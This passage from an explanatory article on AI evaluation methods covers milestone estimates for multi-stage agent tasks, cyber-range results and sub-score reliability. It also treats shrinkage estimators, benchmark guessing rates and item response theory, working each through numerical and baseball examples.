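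Resuming from saved runs corrects this if the saved state includes the factor. Every run that passed stage one already has the good package, so it will pass stage two, and the product is 50% × 100% = 50%. This may be one reason Højmark and colleagues, who resumed from saved runs, got accurate estimates under strict grading. Saving a run would not preserve a factor outside it, such as how busy a server was that day.

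Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the package that is good for stage one always makes stage two fail, testing each stage from a fresh state still gives an estimate of 25%, but the agent can never finish the task. The success rate on a stage can also depend on resources the agent has already used. An agent that passes the early stages slowly may have no time left for the last one, even though it would pass that stage from a prepared state with the clock reset.

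The other main source of error is that agents may not follow the planned route. On the scavenger hunt, 79 of the 100 full runs ended with the right answer, but 33 of those 79 had not submitted every intermediate result in order. In one math problem, the researchers expected a speed in kilometers per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where an agent could start with any of several faults, so any fixed sequence would exclude valid solutions.

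If success is rare, a milestone estimate that misses some routes may still be more accurate than the success rate from full runs. Suppose that in the four-stage example other routes raise the true success rate from 0.81% to 1.2%. The milestone estimate is then too low by about 0.4 percentage points on average. With noise included, its typical error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 points for the success rate from 40 full runs. But on a task like the scavenger hunt, the success rate from 100 full runs has a standard error of four points, while the milestone estimate is off by 40.

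In evaluations of dangerous abilities, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. Leaving out a route to success always lowers a milestone estimate, so the estimate is a poor upper limit on what an agent can do unless every route passes through the same stages.

### What forty failures can rule out

Phuong and colleagues used the method on a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Two Gemini models failed all ten of their attempts at every stage. From these 40 failures, the researchers calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run would succeed. But a model in public use could make far more than one attempt.

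Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask how many attempts such a record can cover. They count each try at a single stage as one attempt and look for the largest number that keeps the chance of completing the task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

| After a failure, the agent | Attempts that 40 stage failures can cover |
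|---|---|
| Starts the whole task again | 169 by a general formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Keeps every stage it has passed | 10 |

To derive these numbers, suppose every stage has the same success rate. The highest rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of 40 failures in a row is 8.8%. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. A run of four can start at any of the first 166 of the 169 attempts, and 166 chances of 1 in 16,600 add up to just under 1%.

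An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, whenever they occur. The chance of at least four is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and just over 1% in 11. At these stage rates, the agent would be almost certain to finish in 169 attempts. While the risk of finishing is small and the number of attempts is large, doubling the attempts doubles the risk for an agent that starts again each time, but multiplies it by about 16 for one that keeps its progress through four stages.

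Many real tasks fall in between. For example, an agent may keep a finished program but lose access to a server. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks with checkpoints at only some stages. With the same number of stage tests, a task with more checkpoints needs a tighter limit on attempts.

Their limits hold only if the success rates from prepared states are at least as high as any the agent would have in use, whatever has happened before, and if the agent can't skip a stage or complete the task another way. The 40 failures test neither condition. A hidden factor can violate the first. In the researchers' general version of the software-package example, a factor with probability r decides both stages, so the task succeeds with probability r, but multiplying the stage rates gives r². An agent that learns from its failures would also violate the first condition.

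### Cyber ranges

On some all-or-nothing tests, models have recently gone from never succeeding to always succeeding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to compromise from start to finish. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

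A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. But the rate is clearly high enough to measure with full runs, so an evaluator does not need the milestone method to estimate it.

Stage results would be more useful for understanding GPT-5.6 Sol. It would score zero whether it usually failed at the beginning or just before the end, but the two cases would warrant very different warnings about the next model. If a range had ten equally hard stages, raising the success rate at each from 60% to 98% would raise the overall rate from 0.6% to 82%. A jump like that could come from steady progress on the stages, a new ability at one difficult stage, or both, and we couldn't tell which from counts of whole runs.

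The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on short, separate challenges and on longer scenarios that require a complete attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. Its average success rate on the scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the results on the short challenges and the scenarios fits the idea that errors accumulate over a long task. But it doesn't measure that effect, because solving a challenge at least once is easier than solving it reliably, and the short challenges are not the stages of the scenarios.

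Zero Energy would also be hard to divide into milestones. AISI built the range without deliberately planting a way in, and the models found routes that its designers had not placed there. A list of stages written in advance would probably have missed some of those routes, so a milestone estimate could have been too low for models that succeeded every time.

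## How much a sub-score can be trusted

### Fewer items, more luck

A sub-score comes from fewer items than the headline score, so it is noisier. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on 500 items and 6.5 points on 50.

Suppose a 500-item benchmark has ten topics with 50 items each, and a model's underlying skill is exactly 70% in every topic. Its ten sub-scores will still differ by chance. On average, the highest will be about 1.54 standard errors above the mean and the lowest equally far below it, so the best topic will typically score near 80% and the worst near 60%. This 20-point gap is due entirely to chance, though it looks like a strength and a weakness. On new items, both topics would probably score near 70%.

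Many benchmarks have even fewer items per topic. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, compiles an Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks. One has 70 science tasks in five domains, an average of 14 per domain, and another has 100 document-reading tasks in ten domains, an average of 10. If a model scores 70% in a domain on a single run, the standard error of that score is about 12 points with 14 tasks and 14.5 points with 10. The company runs each science task three times and each document task five times, but repetition reduces only the variation between runs.

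Educational testers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) used an exam for future elementary-school teachers to show how unstable ten-item sub-scores are. They divided its 30 mathematics and 30 science questions into three short tests of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. On the first test, 384 people got 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, and a teacher would probably have told them to work on their science. But on each of the other two tests, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 people got 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first test, and only about half of them did better in science again. This second pattern was less likely to recur partly because the mathematics questions were somewhat easier on average.

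### Reliability and Kelley's formula

How far to trust a sub-score depends on how its noise compares with the real differences between models. Reliability expresses this as a share of the variance:

reliability = variance of underlying skill / (variance of underlying skill + variance of noise)

A reliability of 1 means that all the differences between models' scores are real, and 0 means that they are all noise. In the 1920s, the American educational statistician Truman Kelley used reliability to correct individual scores:

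estimate = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Suppose a group of models averages 70% in geometry, and the standard deviation of their underlying skill is 8 points. If a score based on 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 points, its reliability is 64 / (64 + 42), or about 0.60. If one of the models scores 80%, the best estimate of its skill is 70 + 0.60 × 10 = 76%. Pulling a score toward a group average is called shrinkage. Here it reduces the typical error from 6.5 points to about 5.

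Palmer's simulated baseball seasons can be used to check Kelley's formula. In the simulation, teams that won 90 games had an average skill of 86.5 wins. With a reliability of about two-thirds, the formula gives a close estimate of 81 + 0.67 × 9, or about 87 wins.

For the 2025 Guardians, the same calculation turns 88 wins into about 86, far above their 75.5 second-order wins. The estimates differ because Kelley's formula uses only the fact that good records tend to be lucky, while second-order wins also use Cleveland's hits and walks, which were those of a below-average team.

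Shrinkage can change which of a model's topics looks best. Suppose the model also scores 78% in algebra, on 500 items, and the group has the same mean and spread in algebra as in geometry. The reliability of the algebra score is about 0.94, so it shrinks only to 77.5%, while the geometry score shrinks from 80% to 76%, which puts algebra slightly ahead. If every sub-score had the same reliability and group mean, shrinkage would bring them closer together without changing their order.

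Reliability also depends on which models are in the group. Among a few leading models, the standard deviation of geometry skill might be 3 points instead of 8. With the same 50 items, reliability would drop from 0.60 to 9 / (9 + 42), or about 0.18. A sub-score that separates strong models from weak ones may therefore be almost useless for choosing between the strongest two.

These examples treat each model as if it had answered its own random set of items. When all the models answer the same 50 items, some of the item noise cancels, as in a paired comparison, so the reliability is somewhat higher.

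### Stein's result and eighteen batters

To use Kelley's formula, an analyst has to know how much the models really differ. The analyst can estimate this from the scores, because any spread beyond what noise would produce must come from real differences.

A theorem that the statistician Charles Stein proved in 1955 gives a further reason to shrink. When there are at least three averages to estimate and the noise follows a normal distribution, shrinking the sample averages by the right amount gives a lower expected total squared error than using them unchanged, whatever the true values are (Morris and Lysy, 2012, *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*). The averages need not be related, although the gain is small if the true values are far apart compared with the noise.

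Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried this on baseball. A player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats, so a player with 18 hits in 45 at-bats has an average of .400. They used the averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season.

In a simple version of their calculation, the shrinkage factor, which plays the part of reliability, is

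factor = 1 − (k − 3) × noise variance / sum of squared distances from the group mean

Here k is the number of players. The group averaged .265, so the noise variance over 45 at-bats was .265 × .735 / 45, or about 0.0043. The squared distances of the 18 averages from .265 add up to about 0.083. The factor is therefore 1 − 15 × 0.0043 / 0.083, or about 0.21, and each player's average moves almost four-fifths of the way toward .265.

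| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Ellie Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

Efron and Morris report that shrinkage cut the total squared error to less than half that of the plain averages. In the simple version, the error fell from about 0.075 to 0.021, and the shrunk estimate was closer than the plain average for 16 of the 18 players. So after only 45 at-bats, most of the difference between the best and worst hitters was luck.

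### When shrinkage misleads

Stein's result is about total error, so shrinkage can still make an individual estimate worse. Rodriguez hit about as well for the rest of the season as he had at the start, so shrinkage moved his estimate away from the right answer.

Clemente's case is more troubling because he really was much better than the group. His shrunk estimate was .052 too low, nearly as large an error as in his early average, which was .054 too high. An analyst who knew that he had already won four batting titles by 1970 would have pulled his average toward a higher number than .265.

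The same thing can happen to an AI model that is unlike the group its score is pulled toward. Suppose a model built for mathematics scores 95% on the 50 geometry items, while general-purpose models average 70%. With a reliability of 0.60, Kelley's formula gives an estimate of 85%. If mathematics models usually score above 90%, this estimate is too low because of the choice of group. This error is especially likely for new models, since developers release a model partly because it is better than earlier ones.

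One remedy is to limit how far any estimate can move. Efron and Morris also studied such limits and found that they protect unusual cases while giving up only a small part of the overall gain. If the limit were one standard error, or 6.5 points, the mathematics model's estimate would stop at 88.5%.

Another is to shrink a model's sub-score toward what its own results on other topics predict, instead of toward other models. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) tested this on language models answering multiple-choice questions. It compared three estimates of a model's accuracy on a topic: the plain sub-score, a regression that uses the model's answers to questions on other topics, and a weighted combination of the two. The table gives the mean squared error of the regression and the combination relative to that of the plain sub-score, for the median dataset.

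| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression alone was slightly better than the plain sub-score with ten questions but much worse with 50, because the plain sub-score was then less noisy while the regression still missed whatever was peculiar to the topic. The combination was better than the plain sub-score at all three sizes, but with 50 questions it reduced squared error by only 14%, which lowers the typical error by about 7%. A developer who can add more questions would gain more from doing so than from using the combination.

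### Whether the total predicts better

A sub-score may be fairly reliable and still unnecessary. If models that are good at algebra are nearly always good at geometry, their results on all 500 items may be a better guide to their geometry skill than their results on just the 50 geometry items.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to check. A test taker's true sub-score is what they would average on many similar sets of questions about the topic. Haberman's test estimates it once from the observed sub-score, with Kelley's formula, and once from the total score. It then asks how much each estimate reduces the mean squared error, compared with assuming that everyone is average:

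proportional reduction = 1 − mean squared error of the estimate / variance of the true sub-scores

When the estimate uses the sub-score, the proportional reduction in mean squared error equals the sub-score's reliability. When it uses the total, the reduction equals the total's reliability multiplied by the squared correlation between true sub-scores and true totals. A sub-score adds value only if it gives a larger reduction than the total does.

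Sinharay and colleagues give the example of an imaginary candidate on the teachers' exam who gets 12 of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. Kelley's formula, with a reliability of 0.85, gives an estimate of 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4), or 13.1. But the candidate's total of 75 is close to the average of 78.6, so an estimate based on the total alone is higher, at 18.3. A weighted combination of the sub-score and the total gives 14.4.

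The exam's four subjects had these proportional reductions in error:

| Subject | From the sub-score | From the total | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics sub-score passes the test. For the other three subjects, the whole exam is a better guide to a candidate's skill than the 30 questions on the subject. Combining the sub-score with the total does best in every subject, so even a sub-score that fails the test can add useful information.

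The ten-question tests show the same effect without any formula. Scores on ten science questions had a correlation of 0.42 with scores on a second set of ten science questions. Combining the second set with ten mathematics questions raised the correlation to 0.50, so the combined score predicted science scores better than the science questions alone.

*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) applied Haberman's test to 25 real exams. On 16 of them, no sub-score added value, although test-takers receive sub-scores on several of those exams. On the other nine, which all averaged at least 24 questions per sub-score, only some of the sub-scores passed. Sinharay's simulations suggest that to add value, a sub-score needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other sub-scores below about 0.85, after correcting for noise.

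### What the test implies for AI benchmarks

Apparently nobody has published a version of Haberman's test for an AI benchmark, but the earlier example suggests how demanding it would be. The 50-item geometry sub-score has a reliability of 0.60. If the models' overall skill had the same 8-point spread, a 500-item total would have a reliability of about 0.94. The geometry sub-score would then pass only if the correlation between true geometry skill and true overall skill were below √(0.60 / 0.94), or about 0.80.

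Many AI sub-scores probably don't meet that condition. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) concluded from language models' results on six benchmarks that most of the benchmarks measure a similar property. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study's statistical model, a type explained in the next section, fit the data poorly.

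Thousands of people took the teachers' exam, but a benchmark may have results for only a few dozen AI models. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.62 to 0.90. Many of those models are also versions of one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Haberman's method does not account for sampling error, as *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) had already proposed significance tests to deal with it.

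A sub-score based on few questions can still be reliable if it measures something narrow. Sinharay and colleagues mention a personality questionnaire whose 30 sub-scores, with only eight questions each, had an average reliability of 0.75. That was higher than the reliability of three of the four 30-question sub-scores on the teachers' exam. Each sub-score on the questionnaire covers a single trait, such as anxiety, whereas a subject like science contains many separate skills. For an AI benchmark, this suggests looking for sub-scores that measure a different kind of behavior rather than the same behavior on another topic.

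### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can admit it or guess. Ordinary accuracy gives zero either way, so a developer who wants a high accuracy score has no reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, measures the guessing separately:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

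The company calls this the hallucination rate. It also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, and models write their own answers instead of picking from a list.

The rates differ widely, even among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

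| Model | Correct answers | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

The two approximate figures follow from the other numbers in their rows. Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but has a lower net score, because it also gives many more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but it guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

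Suppose two models each answer 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly, so both have an accuracy score of 60%. Of the remaining 1,200 questions, a model with a 4% rate gets 48 wrong and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered, while a model with a 59% rate gets 708 wrong. When the first model gives a user a full answer, that answer is wrong less than 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the second.

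These differences are too large to be noise. Even for Claude Fable 5.2, which failed to answer only about 630 questions correctly, the standard error of the guessing rate is about 2 points. The rate also seems fairly stable when the questions change. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, before revising the question set, and 50% in October. Astra's September rate was down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

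Comparing scores on the benchmark's public and private questions gives a direct check on the reliability of the net score, which combines knowledge and guessing. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. The models range from very weak to very strong, which raises the correlation, so it would probably be lower among the leading few.

The headline index is a poor guide to the guessing rate. In the November results, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with guessing rates of 11%, 50%, 55% and 59% all had index scores between 57 and 62. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the rate a weight of 5% in the index, so the difference between 4% and 59% changes the index by only 2.75 points. Applying Haberman's test would require results from many more models, but the guessing rate looks like a good candidate to pass because it is precise and hard to predict from a model's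 overall score.

The rates still need to be compared with care because they depend on reasoning effort. In the benchmark's results, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort. Each model's rate also comes from a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate covers the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly, which are probably very hard, while Gemini 4 Argon's covers 52%, including many that other models can answer. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the questions that neither answered correctly.

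## Adjusting for question difficulty and estimating a common ability

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and adjusts for it, much as third-order wins adjust for a team's opponents.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model. It gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b:

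probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the analyst has to choose where to put zero on the scale.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a, to each item:

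probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A question's discrimination measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of success, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the question separates the two models much less well.

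James's Pythagorean formula is a case of the two-parameter formula. RS² / (RS² + RA²) equals 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (ln RS − ln RA))), so the logarithm of runs scored corresponds to the ability, the logarithm of runs allowed to the difficulty, and the exponent 2 to the discrimination.

### Models that answered different items

Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 easy items right, and model B gets 55 of 100 hard items right. Some other models, all equally able, answered both sets and got 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones right. If we set their ability to 0, the easy items have a difficulty of −1 and the hard ones +1.

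Rearranging the one-parameter formula gives ability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

| Model | Items answered | Score | Ability | Expected score on easy items | Expected score on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 80% | 0.39 | 80% | 35% |
| B | Hard | 55% | 1.20 | 90% | 55% |

Model B has the higher estimated ability despite its lower score. Its lead is 0.81, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error is slightly too small because it treats the question difficulties as known exactly.

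The comparison depends on the models that answered both sets of items. Without them, B's lower score could mean that its items were harder or that B was weaker, and there would be no way to calculate which. Baseball analysts would have the same problem comparing teams from two leagues that never played each other.

### Why equal totals give equal abilities

When all the models answer the same items, the one-parameter version adds nothing to their ranking. Suppose two models answer five items, and each gets three right:

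| Item difficulty | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | right | wrong |
| −1 | right | wrong |
| 0 | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | right |
| 2 | wrong | right |

Model D solved the hardest items, but both models get an ability of about 0.59. The reason lies in how the analyst finds θ, by choosing the value that makes the recorded answers most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

θ × (number right) − (sum of b over the items answered correctly) − (sum of ln(1 + e^(θ − b)) over all items)

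The middle term depends on which items the model solved, but it does not contain θ, so it cannot affect the best value of θ. The last term is the same for every model that took the test. The ability estimate therefore depends only on the number of correct answers. In effect, D's surprising failures on the easy items lower its estimate exactly as much as its surprising successes on the hard ones raise it.

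The pattern of answers can still warn of a problem. According to the formula, a model of any ability is about 400 times as likely to produce C's answers as D's, so an analyst who saw D's answers should suspect that the easy items were defective or that the formula does not describe this model well.

In the two-parameter version, each correct answer earns credit equal to the item's discrimination. If the two easiest items had a discrimination of 0.5, the middle one 1 and the two hardest 1.5, C would earn 2 and D would earn 4, so D would get the higher ability estimate. The credit still doesn't depend on difficulty itself, so if the easy items had the high discriminations instead, C would get the higher estimate.

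Weighting items by their discrimination can remove some luck from the score, because an item that strong and weak models pass about equally often adds mostly noise to the total. The analyst estimates each item's discrimination from other models' answers, which the headline score does not use.

### Choosing items to suit the model

Once an analyst knows the items' difficulties, they can also choose which items to give each model. A very easy item reveals little about a strong model, since it will almost certainly succeed. The usual measure of how much an item reveals is its Fisher information:

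information = a² × p × (1 − p)

An item gives the most information when p, the chance of success, is 50%. The standard error of an ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred items a model has an even chance of solving give a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.46 for a hundred items it solves 95% of the time. Adaptive testing therefore re-estimates the ability after each answer and chooses the most informative remaining item.

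In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models during training. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They then scored 61 to 94 checkpoints of each of six other models in three ways: accuracy on randomly chosen items, estimated ability on randomly chosen items, and estimated ability on adaptively chosen items.

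To measure validity, the researchers used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability, and recorded how many places off the prediction was. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of the rises and falls in a score during training and compared the total with the score's overall change. A perfectly steady climb gives a ratio of about 1.

| Measure (lower is better) | Items | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, adaptive items |
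|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Rises and falls | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Rises and falls | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Rises and falls | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, scoring by ability instead of accuracy cut the rank error by 6.3 places, and choosing items adaptively cut it by another 1.9. Ability scoring reduced noise by 2.0, while adaptive choice reduced it by 11.7. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that ability scoring mainly improves validity and adaptive choice mainly reduces variance. On the 10-item test, however, ability scoring reduced noise more than adaptive choice did. With 500 random items, ability scoring slightly increased noise.

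Adaptive testing also avoided mislabeled questions. In a set of 100 items from MMLU, it included one about once in 100 tests, while random selection included one in most tests. If the answer key is wrong, strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the method rarely picks it.

The method works less well for new models that are stronger than any used to set the difficulties. Items that none of the earlier models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and the test can no longer rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulties regularly.

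### Separating the model from the scaffold

For agents, a single ability covers both the language model and its scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split it into two parts:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

Suppose a model with an ability of 1 attempts a task with a difficulty of 1.5. It has a 50% chance of success in a scaffold with an ability of 0.5 and a 27% chance in one with an ability of −0.5.

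Estimating the model's and the scaffold's contributions separately requires models that have run in more than one scaffold and scaffolds that have run more than one model. If each model ran only in its own scaffold, the data would determine only the sum of the two contributions. Separate estimates also help connect leaderboards, since two leaderboards may share many models and scaffolds but few exact pairings.

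The researchers tested their predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For pairings of model and scaffold that were missing from the data, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using only each task's average success rate gave 0.852 and 0.839. The method needs each model and scaffold to have appeared in the data with other partners, as these had, so it would not work for an entirely new one.

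Splitting ability in two does not help with unseen tasks, because their difficulty is unknown. Ge and colleagues estimated that difficulty from each task's description, tests, reference solution and surrounding code. They compared the results with a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate, and with an upper bound from a formula fitted to all the data, including the outcomes it was used to predict.

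| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With estimated difficulty | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software repair tasks, and GSO asks agents to make programs run faster. The estimated difficulties closed between 30% and 54% of the gap to the upper bound. When the researchers withheld a whole benchmark, their best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO. They describe this as a coarse first estimate.

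Because the formula adds the two abilities, it implies that the best model in one scaffold is the best in every scaffold. In the customer-service test described earlier, the models' ranking changed with the scaffold, which contradicts this unless the change was due to chance. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail as developers train models to work with specialized scaffolds. Their evidence for the assumption comes from only two of the four benchmarks, since the other two used the same scaffold for every model.

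We can also use the split to predict a new pairing's ability, which gives a better starting point for shrinkage than the average agent's ability. On SWE-bench Verified, the prediction made before any testing was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. The advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks.

### From one ability to several

A single ability cannot describe a model that is better than its rivals at mathematics and worse at following instructions. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden dimensions, called factors, that explain why models' scores on different tasks rise and fall together:

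score on a task = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + … + a part specific to the task

A loading measures how strongly a task depends on a factor. If the scores are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, the squared loading is the share of the variation in the task's scores that the factor explains.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 tasks and settled on eight factors. They then used two language models to suggest names for the factors, based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

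Some of the groupings are surprising. Faithful summarization and symbolic arithmetic load on the same factor, which the researchers interpret as precision. MMLU, the test of academic subjects, loads on two factors, one named for entailment and bias and the other for social and ethical judgment. The highest loading on the social and ethical factor is only 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the variation in even its highest-loading task, and a user who took its name literally could easily misunderstand what it measures.

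The eight factors were fairly stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models, all eight reappeared in nearly the same directions, and removing any one task hardly changed them. Using six or seven factors merged or lost some of the eight, while using nine or ten added redundant ones.

The factors did less well as an overall score. For 13 models that were also on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the site's ratings, compared with about 0.86 for the plain average of the task scores. With so few models, the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to replace the plain average as an overall score. Maimon and colleagues argue that the votes reflect only some skills, so a good measure of all eight should not match the ratings too closely.

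Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, chose in advance what their factors would mean. They studied 285 models on 12 benchmarks and used a statistical criterion to settle on four abilities. They then tied each ability to one benchmark that they assumed measures nothing else: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning.

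In their formula, a model's abilities depend on its family, its size and the amount of its training data. For mathematics, the coefficient was 0.77 on the logarithm of training data and 0.43 on the logarithm of size. For common sense, size had the larger coefficient (0.84, against 0.38 for data), a difference between the two abilities that an overall average would hide.

The researchers also predicted the scores of larger models from smaller models in the same families. Nearly all the observed scores fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were much wider for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, where scores did not rise cleanly with model size.

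### A hundred named skills

Cognitive diagnosis models use a table of the skills each item requires to estimate how well each test taker has mastered each skill. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built such a table for 9,523 items from MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each item required, and a clustering method merged 13,276 different descriptions into 100 skills. A small neural network then estimated the skills of 3,811 language models from their answers.

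Three annotators checked a sample of 780 matches between skills and questions, and a majority accepted 84% of them. The skill estimates were also stable when the researchers retrained the network from different random starting points, with an average correlation of 0.96 between estimates for the same skill. For a rival method whose dimensions have no fixed meaning, the correlation was close to zero, and aligning the dimensions raised it to at most 0.43.

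SkillEval predicted individual answers with an AUC of 81.73 (on a scale from 0 to 100) for items whose answers from other language models were in the training data. The ordinary two-parameter formula, with one ability per model, scored 86.16 on the same test, so the result does not show that 100 skills predict answers better than one ability. SkillEval's AUC fell to 72.15 for items with no answers in the training data. The two-parameter formula cannot make predictions for those items because it has no estimate of their difficulty.

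Much of the predictive power comes from knowing which items are hard. In another experiment, the researchers gave every new language model the same average skill profile and predicted its answers with an AUC of 68. Estimating each model's own profile from more than 7,600 answers raised the AUC only to 69.

SkillEval also predicted accuracy on the unseen items, with a correlation of 0.989 between predicted and actual scores. This figure pools the five benchmarks, and BBH supplies 61% of the items. The rival method had a higher pooled correlation, 0.993, although it was much less accurate on some benchmarks. The IFEval results are better evidence for SkillEval than the pooled figure, because SkillEval's correlation there was 0.966, compared with 0.718 for the rival.

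The 0.989 was measured on unseen items from the same five benchmarks as the training data, so it isn't evidence that the method works on new kinds of tests. When the researchers withheld all of MuSR and IFEval from training, the AUC on those benchmarks was 46.9, slightly worse than guessing.

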